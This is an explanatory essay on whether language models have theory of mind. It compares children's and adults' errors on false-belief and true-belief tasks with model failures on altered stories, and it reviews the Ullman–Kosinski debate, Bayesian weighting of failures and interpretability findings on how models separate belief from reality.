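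*Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) describes one task in which a child found a pencil in an M&Ms bag, then watched the experimenter replace it with real M&Ms. The child had to say what someone who had not looked inside would think was in the bag. That person would go by the packaging and be right, but many five-year-olds answered "a pencil".

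Fabricius and colleagues think these children use a simple rule, which they call perceptual access reasoning. The children assume that someone who can see the situation knows the facts and will get things right, while someone who can't see it doesn't know and will get things wrong. On the standard task, the rule gives the correct answer because Maxi did not see the move and there is only one wrong place for him to look. On the M&Ms task, it leads the child to pick the wrong contents. Children who follow the rule do not think of knowledge as lasting after the situation changes, so they may expect Maxi to be wrong even if he saw the move, went out and came back.

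Adding a third box should expose this rule, because there are then two wrong places to look. According to *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs Until Age 6 or 7*, from Neuroscience News, young children chose the box where Maxi had left his chocolate half the time and a box that had never held it the other half. But Fabricius and colleagues report in their monograph that small changes in procedure produced large differences in scores on these three-choice tasks, and they say their findings need replication.

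### A strange question

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, traced the pattern over a wider range of ages. They gave 171 children and adults false-belief and true-belief versions of two tasks, an ordinary transfer task and one involving an object with two identities, such as a pen that was also a rattle. In the true-belief version of the transfer task, the protagonist left the room and came back before anyone moved the object, so she saw it move. The table combines the results of both tasks.

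| Age | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not above chance | above chance |
| 3½ | at chance | at chance |
| 4, 5 and 6 | above chance | below chance |
| 8 | above chance | at chance |
| 10 | above chance | above chance |
| Adults | all correct | all correct |

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy think that children from age four understand belief but find the true-belief question odd. The protagonist has just watched the object move, so everyone present knows where she will look, and people rarely discuss a belief unless it might be wrong. A child who is beginning to notice this oddness may wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious, and decide that the obvious answer must be wrong. Three-year-olds are not yet sensitive enough to the oddness to be misled by it, and by about ten, children have learned that adults sometimes ask pointless questions.

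To test this, the researchers made the question more natural by adding a second character. A horse saw the object move and an ape did not, and the children had to say where each thought it was. The ape's mistake gave a reason to ask about the horse as well. On the transfer task, four-year-olds now got about 70% of the true-belief questions right and six-year-olds about 84%. Four-year-olds were right about both characters on 69% of trials and six-year-olds on 83%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their false-belief scores did not differ reliably from those in the earlier experiment, so the extra character seems to have removed a difficulty specific to true beliefs.

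Perceptual access reasoning does not easily explain this result. The horse saw the move, left, and returned before the question. Fabricius and colleagues expect children to treat the situation as new when a character returns, and to assume that the character is ignorant, so the children should have failed.

Fabricius and colleagues object that the wording of the question changed too. The earlier question, in German, was where the protagonist would look first, although the published paper gives it as where she "will look". The experiment with two characters asked what each one thinks. The word "first" may imply that the first search will fail. In a study by Roshan Rai and Peter Mitchell, adding "first" lowered five-year-olds' true-belief score from 85% to 25%.

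That may explain why children failed the earlier questions, but it doesn't explain why they were right about the horse. The finding that one word can lower a score by 60 points also gives some support to Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's general view. It suggests that many of these children could give the right answer but changed it because of what the question seemed to imply.

Later experiments also favour the odd-question account. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) changed the conversation in seven experiments with children aged four to seven, and some of the changes made the difficulty disappear. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?*, replaced the person's belief with a sign in otherwise closely matched tasks, and children had no trouble with true signs. That result rules out a general problem with representations,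 but it may not rule out perceptual access reasoning, because a rule about who has seen what would not apply to a sign.

Failures on the M&Ms task are harder to explain by the oddness of the question. A newcomer who hasn't looked in the bag might well be mistaken about its contents, so it is reasonable to ask what the newcomer thinks. Boyer and colleagues also report that one of their studies ruled out several explanations based on the conversation. The evidence that an odd question causes failures is strongest for the transfer task.

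### Which model errors look like this

The four- to six-year-olds' mistake on the true-belief transfer task closely resembles GPT-4's mistake about the concert tickets. In both stories, the protagonist leaves, comes back, and is present when someone moves the object. The children and the model both answered as though the move had happened while she was away. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it did better on false-belief tasks and worse on true-belief tasks, much as children do between the ages of three and five.

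The resemblance is weaker for other errors. The children did better when a story contrasted a character with a mistaken one, but this contrast did not help GPT-4o in the ExploreToM story about the prototype. The model treated Sarah as mistaken, although she had seen the move and David had not. This is only one story, but the contrast between Sarah and David is the same as that between the horse and the ape.

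Perceptual access reasoning would also produce different errors from davinci-003's. A child who uses that rule should pass the transparent-bag story, because Sam can see the popcorn and so knows what it is. The same child might fail the phone-call story, because John comes home without having seen the cat move, and the child may not count what he heard earlier as a way of knowing. Davinci-003 failed both stories. The predictions about children come from the theory, since the experiments on perceptual access did not use Ullman's stories.

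### Adults and other people's knowledge

Adults do well on simple belief stories but do not always use what they know about other people. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) cite many studies in which adults' own knowledge biased their judgements of what others know and believe.

*Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, showed that adults can fail to use what they know about another person's knowledge or beliefs. Each participant first hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag, knowing that a "director" on the other side of a grid could not see what it was. The participant then moved objects around the grid on the director's instructions. When the director asked for "the tape", he meant a cassette that both of them could see. Over four such requests, 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once, and 46% did so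 at least half the time. Participants made the same error in a second experiment, where they believed that the director was mistaken about what was in the bag.

These participants knew that the director could not see into the bag, but did not always use that knowledge when interpreting what she said. The set-up made this harder, because the hidden object fitted her description better than the visible one. When Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell (2003) used objects that fitted the description equally well, from the earliest moments listeners looked more at the object both people could see, though the one only they could see still distracted them. Paula Rubio-Fernández (2017), in *The director task*, questioned whether such games measure theory of mind at all, since participants can succeed by attending to the right objects.

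Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for a similar bias in an unexpected transfer task in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much of one's own knowledge others share. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

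| What participants knew | Vicki looks in blue | Vicki looks in red |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in another container | 71% | 23% |
| The violin is in the red container | 59% | 34% |

Vicki knows nothing about the move in either case, so participants' knowledge of where the violin is should not affect their answers. When they knew that it was in the red container, which stood in the violin's old place, they thought her more likely to look there. Participants who knew that it was in a purple container, which stood elsewhere, showed no such bias. Birch and Bloom suggest that people's knowledge biases their predictions when they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it, and that the red container's position provided one here.

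The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments for *Do adults show a curse of knowledge in false-belief reasoning?* (2014) and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size originally reported. Even in the original study, participants on average gave the blue container the highest probability.

This bias also cannot explain why adults failed the stories about transparent containers. Knowing where the orange juice actually was would have made them more likely to choose the glass-fronted cabinet, which was the expected answer. The bias more closely resembles the models' mistake on SimpleToM, where they often predicted that Mary would report mould she could not have noticed.

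### Missing a word, or using a familiar solution

Adults also overlook words that contradict what they expect. In *From words to meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark and could have said that something was wrong with the question. In *Moses beats Adam* (1990), Herre van Oostendorp and Sjaak de Mul found that people noticed the mistake more often when the question named Adam, who has less in common with Noah than Moses does.

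In the Moses illusion, people overlook a wrong name in a question about a familiar story. This gives some support to the idea that people failed the transparent-container stories by skimming, since "transparent" is the only word in the sentence that one would not expect in an unexpected transfer story. But a question about a familiar story differs from a belief story, so the illusion does not show how often people miss a relevant word in the latter.

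A person can also read every word and still apply a familiar solution that no longer works. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in *Mechanization in problem solving* (1942), with puzzles about measuring water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 by filling the largest, pouring off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, then enough to fill the 3-unit jar twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

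After several puzzles with this solution, people had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The formula still works, since $49 - 23 - 3 - 3 = 20$, but $23 - 3$ is much quicker. Most people used the formula anyway. They then had to measure 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. Here the formula gives 42, and the solution is $28 - 3$. Many could not solve it, although people without the earlier practice usually could.

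The last puzzle is like a belief story altered to change the answer, because it resembles the practised puzzles but the old method gives the wrong result. However, Luchins's participants had formed their habit minutes earlier, during the experiment, and people who read a single belief story could not form one that way.

### Telling the errors apart

The same wrong answer can therefore come from several kinds of error, and a different change to the task should correct each one.

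| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | The person cannot think of someone as holding a false belief | No simple rewording; the person has to learn the concept |
| Lapse of attention | The person misses or forgets a detail | Drawing attention to the detail |
| Odd question | The person rejects the obvious answer because the question seems too easy | Giving a reason to ask it |
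| Habit from familiar items | The person applies a solution that worked on similar problems | Removing the practice, or warning that the method may fail |
| Curse of knowledge | The person's own knowledge affects the judgement | Keeping the facts from the person |

These corrections are imperfect tests because they can also help for other reasons. In many true-belief studies, experimenters reminded children just before the question that the protagonist had seen the object move. In most of those conditions, every child answered correctly, according to Fabricius and colleagues. The reminder could have made up for a lapse of attention, made the question seem less odd, or kept the children from applying the rule about who can see the object now.

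Random lapses of attention are unlikely to explain most of the true-belief failures, because children answer consistently across trials. Someone whose attention lapses should fail some trials and pass others, whereas someone who lacks the concept should fail nearly every trial. In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's study of three- to five-year-olds, between 83% and 96% of the children, depending on the task, got both trials right or both wrong. But a child who finds a question odd once will probably find it odd again, so consistency doesn't show whether the failures come from a missing concept or an odd question.

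## Whether failure on altered stories refutes theory of mind

Children and adults fail some altered false-belief tasks, so a single wrong answer cannot prove that a model lacks theory of mind. It may still be evidence, and its strength depends partly on how often a reasoner with theory of mind would make the same mistake and partly on the definition of theory of mind, which researchers have not agreed on.

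### Starting from doubt

Ullman thinks researchers should begin with a strong presumption that language models have not developed theory of mind, because people attribute minds too readily. They see faces in clouds and ascribe mental states to the wind, and he expects them to do the same with a program that writes fluently about what a character believes. He thinks a machine could have theory of mind, and suggests building it by combining language models with existing computational models of how people reason about minds, instead of waiting for it to emerge from training on more text.

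He also argues that an instructive failure should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as $5 \times 5$ and $3 \times 7$ correctly, then fails completely on $213 \times 261$. Its average is above 99%, but we learn more about the machine from the failure than from the successes, because a general multiplication procedure would have worked on the larger numbers too, whereas a memorised table of answers would not.

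How much a failure counts against theory of mind also depends on the kind of error. If the correct answer to a multiplication problem is 55,593, someone who answers 55,493 has probably slipped while adding, but someone who answers 21 has probably not multiplied the numbers at all. Davinci-003's answers to Ullman's altered stories look more like the second case, since it mostly gave the answer to the original story.

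The comparison with multiplication is imperfect because $213 \times 261$ requires only the usual procedure, repeated a few times, while an altered story may require more than reasoning about beliefs and so be a less clean test. The story with the friend's warning comes close to requiring only that reasoning, but the story with the glass chest does not.

Ullman's worry about published tests follows from the same example. Someone could add $213 \times 261$ to the machine's table, and the machine would then pass without having learned to multiply. Likewise, training on many altered stories could help a model with similar stories without changing how it finds the answers. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, call this "training away". They consider it a particular problem for closed models, because companies can keep updating them on the questions researchers send. They therefore recommend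 open models that stay fixed. De Haan and colleagues' new stories protect against memorised wording, but not against training on the same kinds of change.

### Tests that work for children but not for machines

Kosinski argued that either a model that passes the tests has theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it in people either. Ullman rejects this dilemma even for a future model that passes every variation. He argues that when we judge whether someone understands something, we consider the process that produced the answer as well as the answer.

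He takes this point from the philosopher Ned Block. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of a limited length. The machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. But it would only be looking up replies, so Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

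Hu and colleagues give a similar example with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its forehead where the dot is, that suggests it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

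These examples show that there are options besides Kosinski's two, but not that language models resemble the robot. We know how the robot works because the engineer wrote its rule, whereas nobody wrote GPT-4 a rule for answering false-belief stories. Ullman suspects a different process because children receive far less language than models do and we have reason to think the two are structured differently. Those are reasons for doubt, but they don't identify the process a model uses.

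If a right answer cannot show that a model has theory of mind, because the process behind the answer matters, then a wrong answer alone cannot show that the model lacks it.

### Kosinski's reply

In his 2024 paper, Kosinski argues that researchers should interpret a model's mistakes as rigorously as its successes. He objects that Ullman used two of Kosinski's 40 tasks to write eight stories that davinci-003 failed. Kosinski compares failed tasks to white swans and solved tasks to black swans. Finding a few white swans does not prove there are no black ones or show the proportion of each.

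He is right that eight chosen stories cannot provide a failure rate. But Ullman only needed to show that the model's successes did not reflect a general ability, and a few clear failures can do that, as in the multiplication example.

Kosinski adds that no study can prove that models lack theory of mind, because statistical tests can only reject a null hypothesis or fail to reject it. Applied strictly, this argument would also prevent psychologists from concluding anything from two-year-olds' failures. A study can still show that scores are far below what the ability would normally produce, even if it cannot prove that the ability is completely absent.

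His last point is that a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested, as in his regatta example. This objection is hard to answer for the stories with transparent containers, but it is weak for the story with the friend's warning.

Kosinski's revised tasks include controls very similar to Ullman's friend and phone-call stories. In one, a cousin phones Sam, says that the bag has popcorn in it and tells her to ignore the label, and Sam believes her cousin. GPT-4 completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. In another, Mark phones John to say that he has moved the cat to the box, and GPT-4 always completed the story with John looking there.

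However, Kosinski put the new information at the end of both stories. In Ullman's versions it comes earlier, since the friend speaks before Sam reads the label and Mark phones before moving the cat. A model that gives too much weight to whatever comes last could therefore pass Kosinski's controls and fail Ullman's stories. A third control gives this some support. In it, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the false label, and GPT-4 chose "popcorn" less often, 88.5% of the time. But this is only one story, and the model still usually got it right. None of the controls for the popcorn story uses a transparent bag.

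Kosinski also addresses the question of process, starting from John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows instructions, does not understand language. Kosinski agrees that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but thinks the room is comparable to a single neuron and not to a whole network. His argument runs as follows:

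1. Replace every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator reproduces what that neuron did. The whole should still understand Chinese and have theory of mind.
2. A single room has neither.
3. Start with one room and add more. A few million of them, trained to predict the next word, would form something like a language model. Further additions and changes would eventually produce the complete replica.
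4. Theory of mind must therefore appear somewhere between the single room and the replica.

He leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument supports the view that theory of mind does not require biological neurons, which Ullman already accepts. But the replica has theory of mind because it preserves what the brain does, and the dispute is about whether training on text has produced anything similar.

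Kosinski also cites Turing's view that the difference between having an ability and behaving as if one had it matters little in practice. This is persuasive for a system that behaves correctly everywhere, but a system that matches familiar plots will give different answers from one that works out beliefs as soon as the plot changes, and people who rely on them would notice.

### A letter from researchers who study animals' methods

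In a letter published in July 2025 in the same journal as Kosinski's paper, Pang and colleagues draw on research into animal minds. Morgan's Canon is a rule in that field against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. Pang and colleagues concede that the rule may lack justification, but think it is also a mistake to overlook explanations based on learned associations.

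Pang and colleagues think developers have probably trained or engineered newer models explicitly to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. Such a model should attribute false beliefs whenever a story resembles the test. They therefore propose making the container in the story transparent, an idea they take from an experiment on whether chimpanzees can infer what a competitor sees. If a model still attributes a false belief, they would treat the error as a sign of explicit training.

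Ullman had already run this test in 2023, and davinci-003 failed the direct prompt. But the error is not evidence of explicit training specifically, because a model could learn the usual plot from ordinary text. People also failed Strachan and colleagues' stories about transparent containers. Children aged four to six attribute false beliefs to characters who watched an object move, though nobody trained them to. The letter offers no direct evidence that any developer trained a model on these tasks.

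Pang and colleagues' other proposals are more useful. They want tasks with radically different plots, since Kosinski's new stories changed the details but kept the pattern. They also want several kinds of evidence before anyone credits a model with theory of mind, though they don't rule out that a model could have it. As of October 2026, Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### Matching people's answers or matching their reasoning

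Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose that people observe an action $A$ and infer a mental state $M$, using some computation $f$. A model receives the same observation and infers $M'$, using $f'$. A researcher can ask whether the answers match or whether the computations do:

$$M' = M \qquad \text{or} \qquad f' = f$$

A stricter claim is that the shared computation also uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, and works backwards from an action to its likely cause. Hu and colleagues say that most evidence for theory of mind in models shows that their answers match people's, whereas most evidence against it comes from altered stories and suggests that the computations differ. Both sides could be right, since a model could reach the same answers through a different computation. Hu and colleagues favour comparing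 computations.

If matching human answers is enough to show theory of mind, researchers have to find out how people answer the altered stories before they count a model's answer as a failure. By that standard, GPT-4's answer to the glass-cabinet story would hardly count as an error, because people tended to give the same answer, but its answer to the text-message story would count as one.

If theory of mind depends on how a model computes its answers, each failure is only a clue about that computation, but nobody has settled which computation people use. Some psychologists think people apply a theory, others that they simulate the other person with their own decision-making, and others that they connect visible features directly to mental states. In their test of GPT-4o, Muchovej and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a language model has a coherent causal model of mental states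 and behaviour, human-like or not. By that standard, contradictory answers are especially strong evidence against a model. In davinci-003's answers, for example, Sam believes the transparent bag holds chocolate but loves eating the popcorn in it.

The other difficulty is that altered stories may also test abilities besides theory of mind. As models improve, researchers have to write more complicated stories to make them fail, with longer texts, more characters or more physical reasoning. A model may then answer wrongly because of any of these added demands.

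Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list these extra demands and use control items to check whether models can handle them. They make an exception for systems that could cause emotional or physical harm. Someone deciding whether to release such a system may need to know whether it copes with complicated situations, whatever causes its errors.

### The argument for equal standards

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts his argument and gives an example from false-belief tests. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

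In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf illustrate the distinction with two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows it but fails because of anxiety. Researchers who study people watch for both kinds of misleading result. Millière and Rathkopf say that those who study language models almost always use the distinction to explain away success. Unless these researchers can justify this one-sidedness, it suggests an anthropocentric bias, which includes holding models to standards that people would not meet. Millière and Rathkopf understand the wish to avoid seeing minds where there are none, but don't think anthropocentric bias corrects that mistake.

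*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias that Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", in which researchers compare nonhumans with an inflated idea of human ability. They may demand nearly perfect scores from a model while excusing people's errors as slips. Ullman's assumption that people would find his changes trivial was open to this criticism, which the results on transparent containers partly support.

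Equal treatment also carries a serious risk, because a model's defenders could blame every failure on some unidentified obstacle, and then no result would count against the claim that the model has theory of mind. Psychologists can measure a child's memory and attention with other tasks, and can check whether reducing the load improves the child's score. It is less clear what would prevent a model from using an ability when the whole story is in its input. *Language Models as Models of Language* leaves open whether the distinction applies to models, though it suggests one possible obstacle, interference between competing circuits.

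A defender of Ullman could add that we have other evidence that people understand minds. An adult who gets the glass-cabinet story wrong has shown this understanding thousands of times in daily life, so one error hardly changes our opinion. We have much less evidence of this kind for models, and some of it is disputed.

This justifies drawing different conclusions about a person and a model that make the same mistake, but the same rules of evidence should apply to both. Anyone who excuses a failure should name the obstacle and show that removing it corrects the answer without giving the answer away. To dismiss a success, a critic should name the shortcut and show that the model fails when the shortcut no longer works. The SCALPEL experiments tested whether removing a suspected obstacle would correct GPT-4's answer about the transparent container, but the phrase that worked best came close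 to giving the answer away. No published experiment seems to have run a similar test for davinci-003 and the friend's warning.

### How much one failure should count

Bayes' rule separates what a researcher believed beforehand from what a failure adds. If $T$ means that the reasoner has theory of mind and $F$ that it fails the item, then

$$\frac{P(\text{not } T \mid F)}{P(T \mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{not } T)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(F \mid \text{not } T)}{P(F \mid T)}$$

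Ullman's presumption belongs in the first fraction on the right, which is the odds before the test. The second fraction measures the strength of the evidence.

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a reasoner with theory of mind fails an item 5% of the time and one without it fails 95% of the time. A failure then favours the absence of theory of mind by $0.95/0.05 = 19$ to 1. If the reasoner with theory of mind fails half the time instead, the ratio drops to $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$ to 1. The table shows how a failure in each case would change three starting opinions.

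| Probability of theory of mind before the test | After failing the item with a 5% failure rate | After failing the item with a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 34% |
| 90% | 32% | 83% |

Someone who began 90% confident should have serious doubts after the first kind of failure but be only slightly less confident after the second. The testimony stories are probably closer to the first kind, since people passed them, and the transparent-container stories to the second, since people failed them. Without exact human failure rates, this comparison is only rough.

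Success on the harder item would still be strong evidence for theory of mind, favouring it by $0.50/0.05 = 10$ to 1, because a reasoner without theory of mind rarely passes. Success on an ordinary false-belief story is much weaker evidence, because a reasoner that assumes the protagonist is always wrong also passes.

Both failure rates are uncertain for models. A model with theory of mind might have weaknesses that people don't, which would raise its failure rate above 5%. A model without it might always name the object's real location. It would then pass most alterations that change the correct answer, and its failure rate would fall below 95%. Either would make a failure weaker evidence against theory of mind.

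### What a pattern of failures adds

If failures are independent, their ratios multiply. Four failures on the harder kind of item would favour the absence of theory of mind by $1.9^4 \approx 13$ to 1, even though each one alone is weak evidence. But failures on similar stories are rarely independent. Suppose that half of all reasoners with theory of mind do not understand transparency and fail every story that depends on it, while the rest pass them all. Four failures on such stories would then favour absence by less than 2 to 1. Fifteen runs of one story have the same problem, because they may repeat a single misreading.

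Failures on stories with different knowledge cues are therefore more informative. Davinci-003 failed the direct prompt in Ullman's four clearest stories, whose cues include a friend's warning and Sam's memory of packing the bag. None of the four involves transparency, so a poor understanding of transparent plastic can't explain the failures. Random lapses can't explain them either, because every error repeated the original story's answer. The simplest explanation is that the model has a strong tendency to give the usual answer whatever the characters know.

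Even a consistent pattern of errors shows only that the errors have a systematic cause. Four- to six-year-olds consistently fail true-belief transfer tasks, but in Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's experiment most of them answered correctly once a second character made the question sensible. A model could likewise have some ability to track beliefs but also a habit that overrides it. Davinci-003's errors do show that it didn't use any such ability reliably.

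### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can study how a model reaches its answers by changing its internal activity and observing how the answers change. Steele, Wen and Han did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), using very short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Their models usually completed a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue" and one about the facts with "red". The researchers wanted to find out how the models kept the belief separate from the fact.

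As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. Steele and colleagues searched for small parts of these lists that control the answer. The simplest version of their test uses two texts, one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and one in which she believes it is red. They copy only the selected numbers from the model's processing of the second text into its processing of the first. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", those numbers control the colour in the answer.

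They found two components. One, which they call a value slot, holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. Changing the slot they located using questions about belief also changed the answers about reality, with roughly 90% of the effect. The other, which they call a router, acts where the model reads the question and selects either the believed colour or the real one as the answer.

To show that the router does not simply carry a colour, the researchers copied it from a text about a different object in a third colour. Suppose Anna believes an object is blue when it is actually red, and the copied component comes from a text about a belief that something else is green. The answer changed to "blue", not "green". This worked in every case, and a separate component had the corresponding effect for reality.

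A model might respond to such copying even if it doesn't normally use the router, so Steele and colleagues removed the router during ordinary runs. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is much more direct evidence of how the model reaches its answers than a test score is.

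They also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. In these stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Switching which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in roughly 99% of cases. The order of the two actions varied, so the model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Its answer depended on what the text said Carol saw.

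That counts against the idea that such models only reproduce familiar endings, but it does not explain the failures on altered stories. Steele and colleagues ran these internal experiments on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the answers were nearly always colours. Their texts state who sees what, so the models never had to work out that someone can see through plastic. The researchers also did not test Ullman's stories. Repeating their interventions on a story such as the friend's warning might show whether a model that fails it has stored the wrong food as Sam's belief or has selected the wrong source for its answer.

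This mechanism may also not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same mechanism handles fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times, so it may be a general way of separating what is actual from what is not. Psychologists faced a similar problem with the false-photograph task, which three-year-olds fail although it involves no beliefs.

Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs. Hu and colleagues had already warned that studying a model's internals cannot settle what theory of mind is, because researchers need a definition before they can decide which components matter. If the definition requires a causal model of how beliefs lead to actions, colour completions cannot test for it. A useful next experiment would be to change what the language model represents Anna as believing and check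 whether its prediction of what she does changes too.
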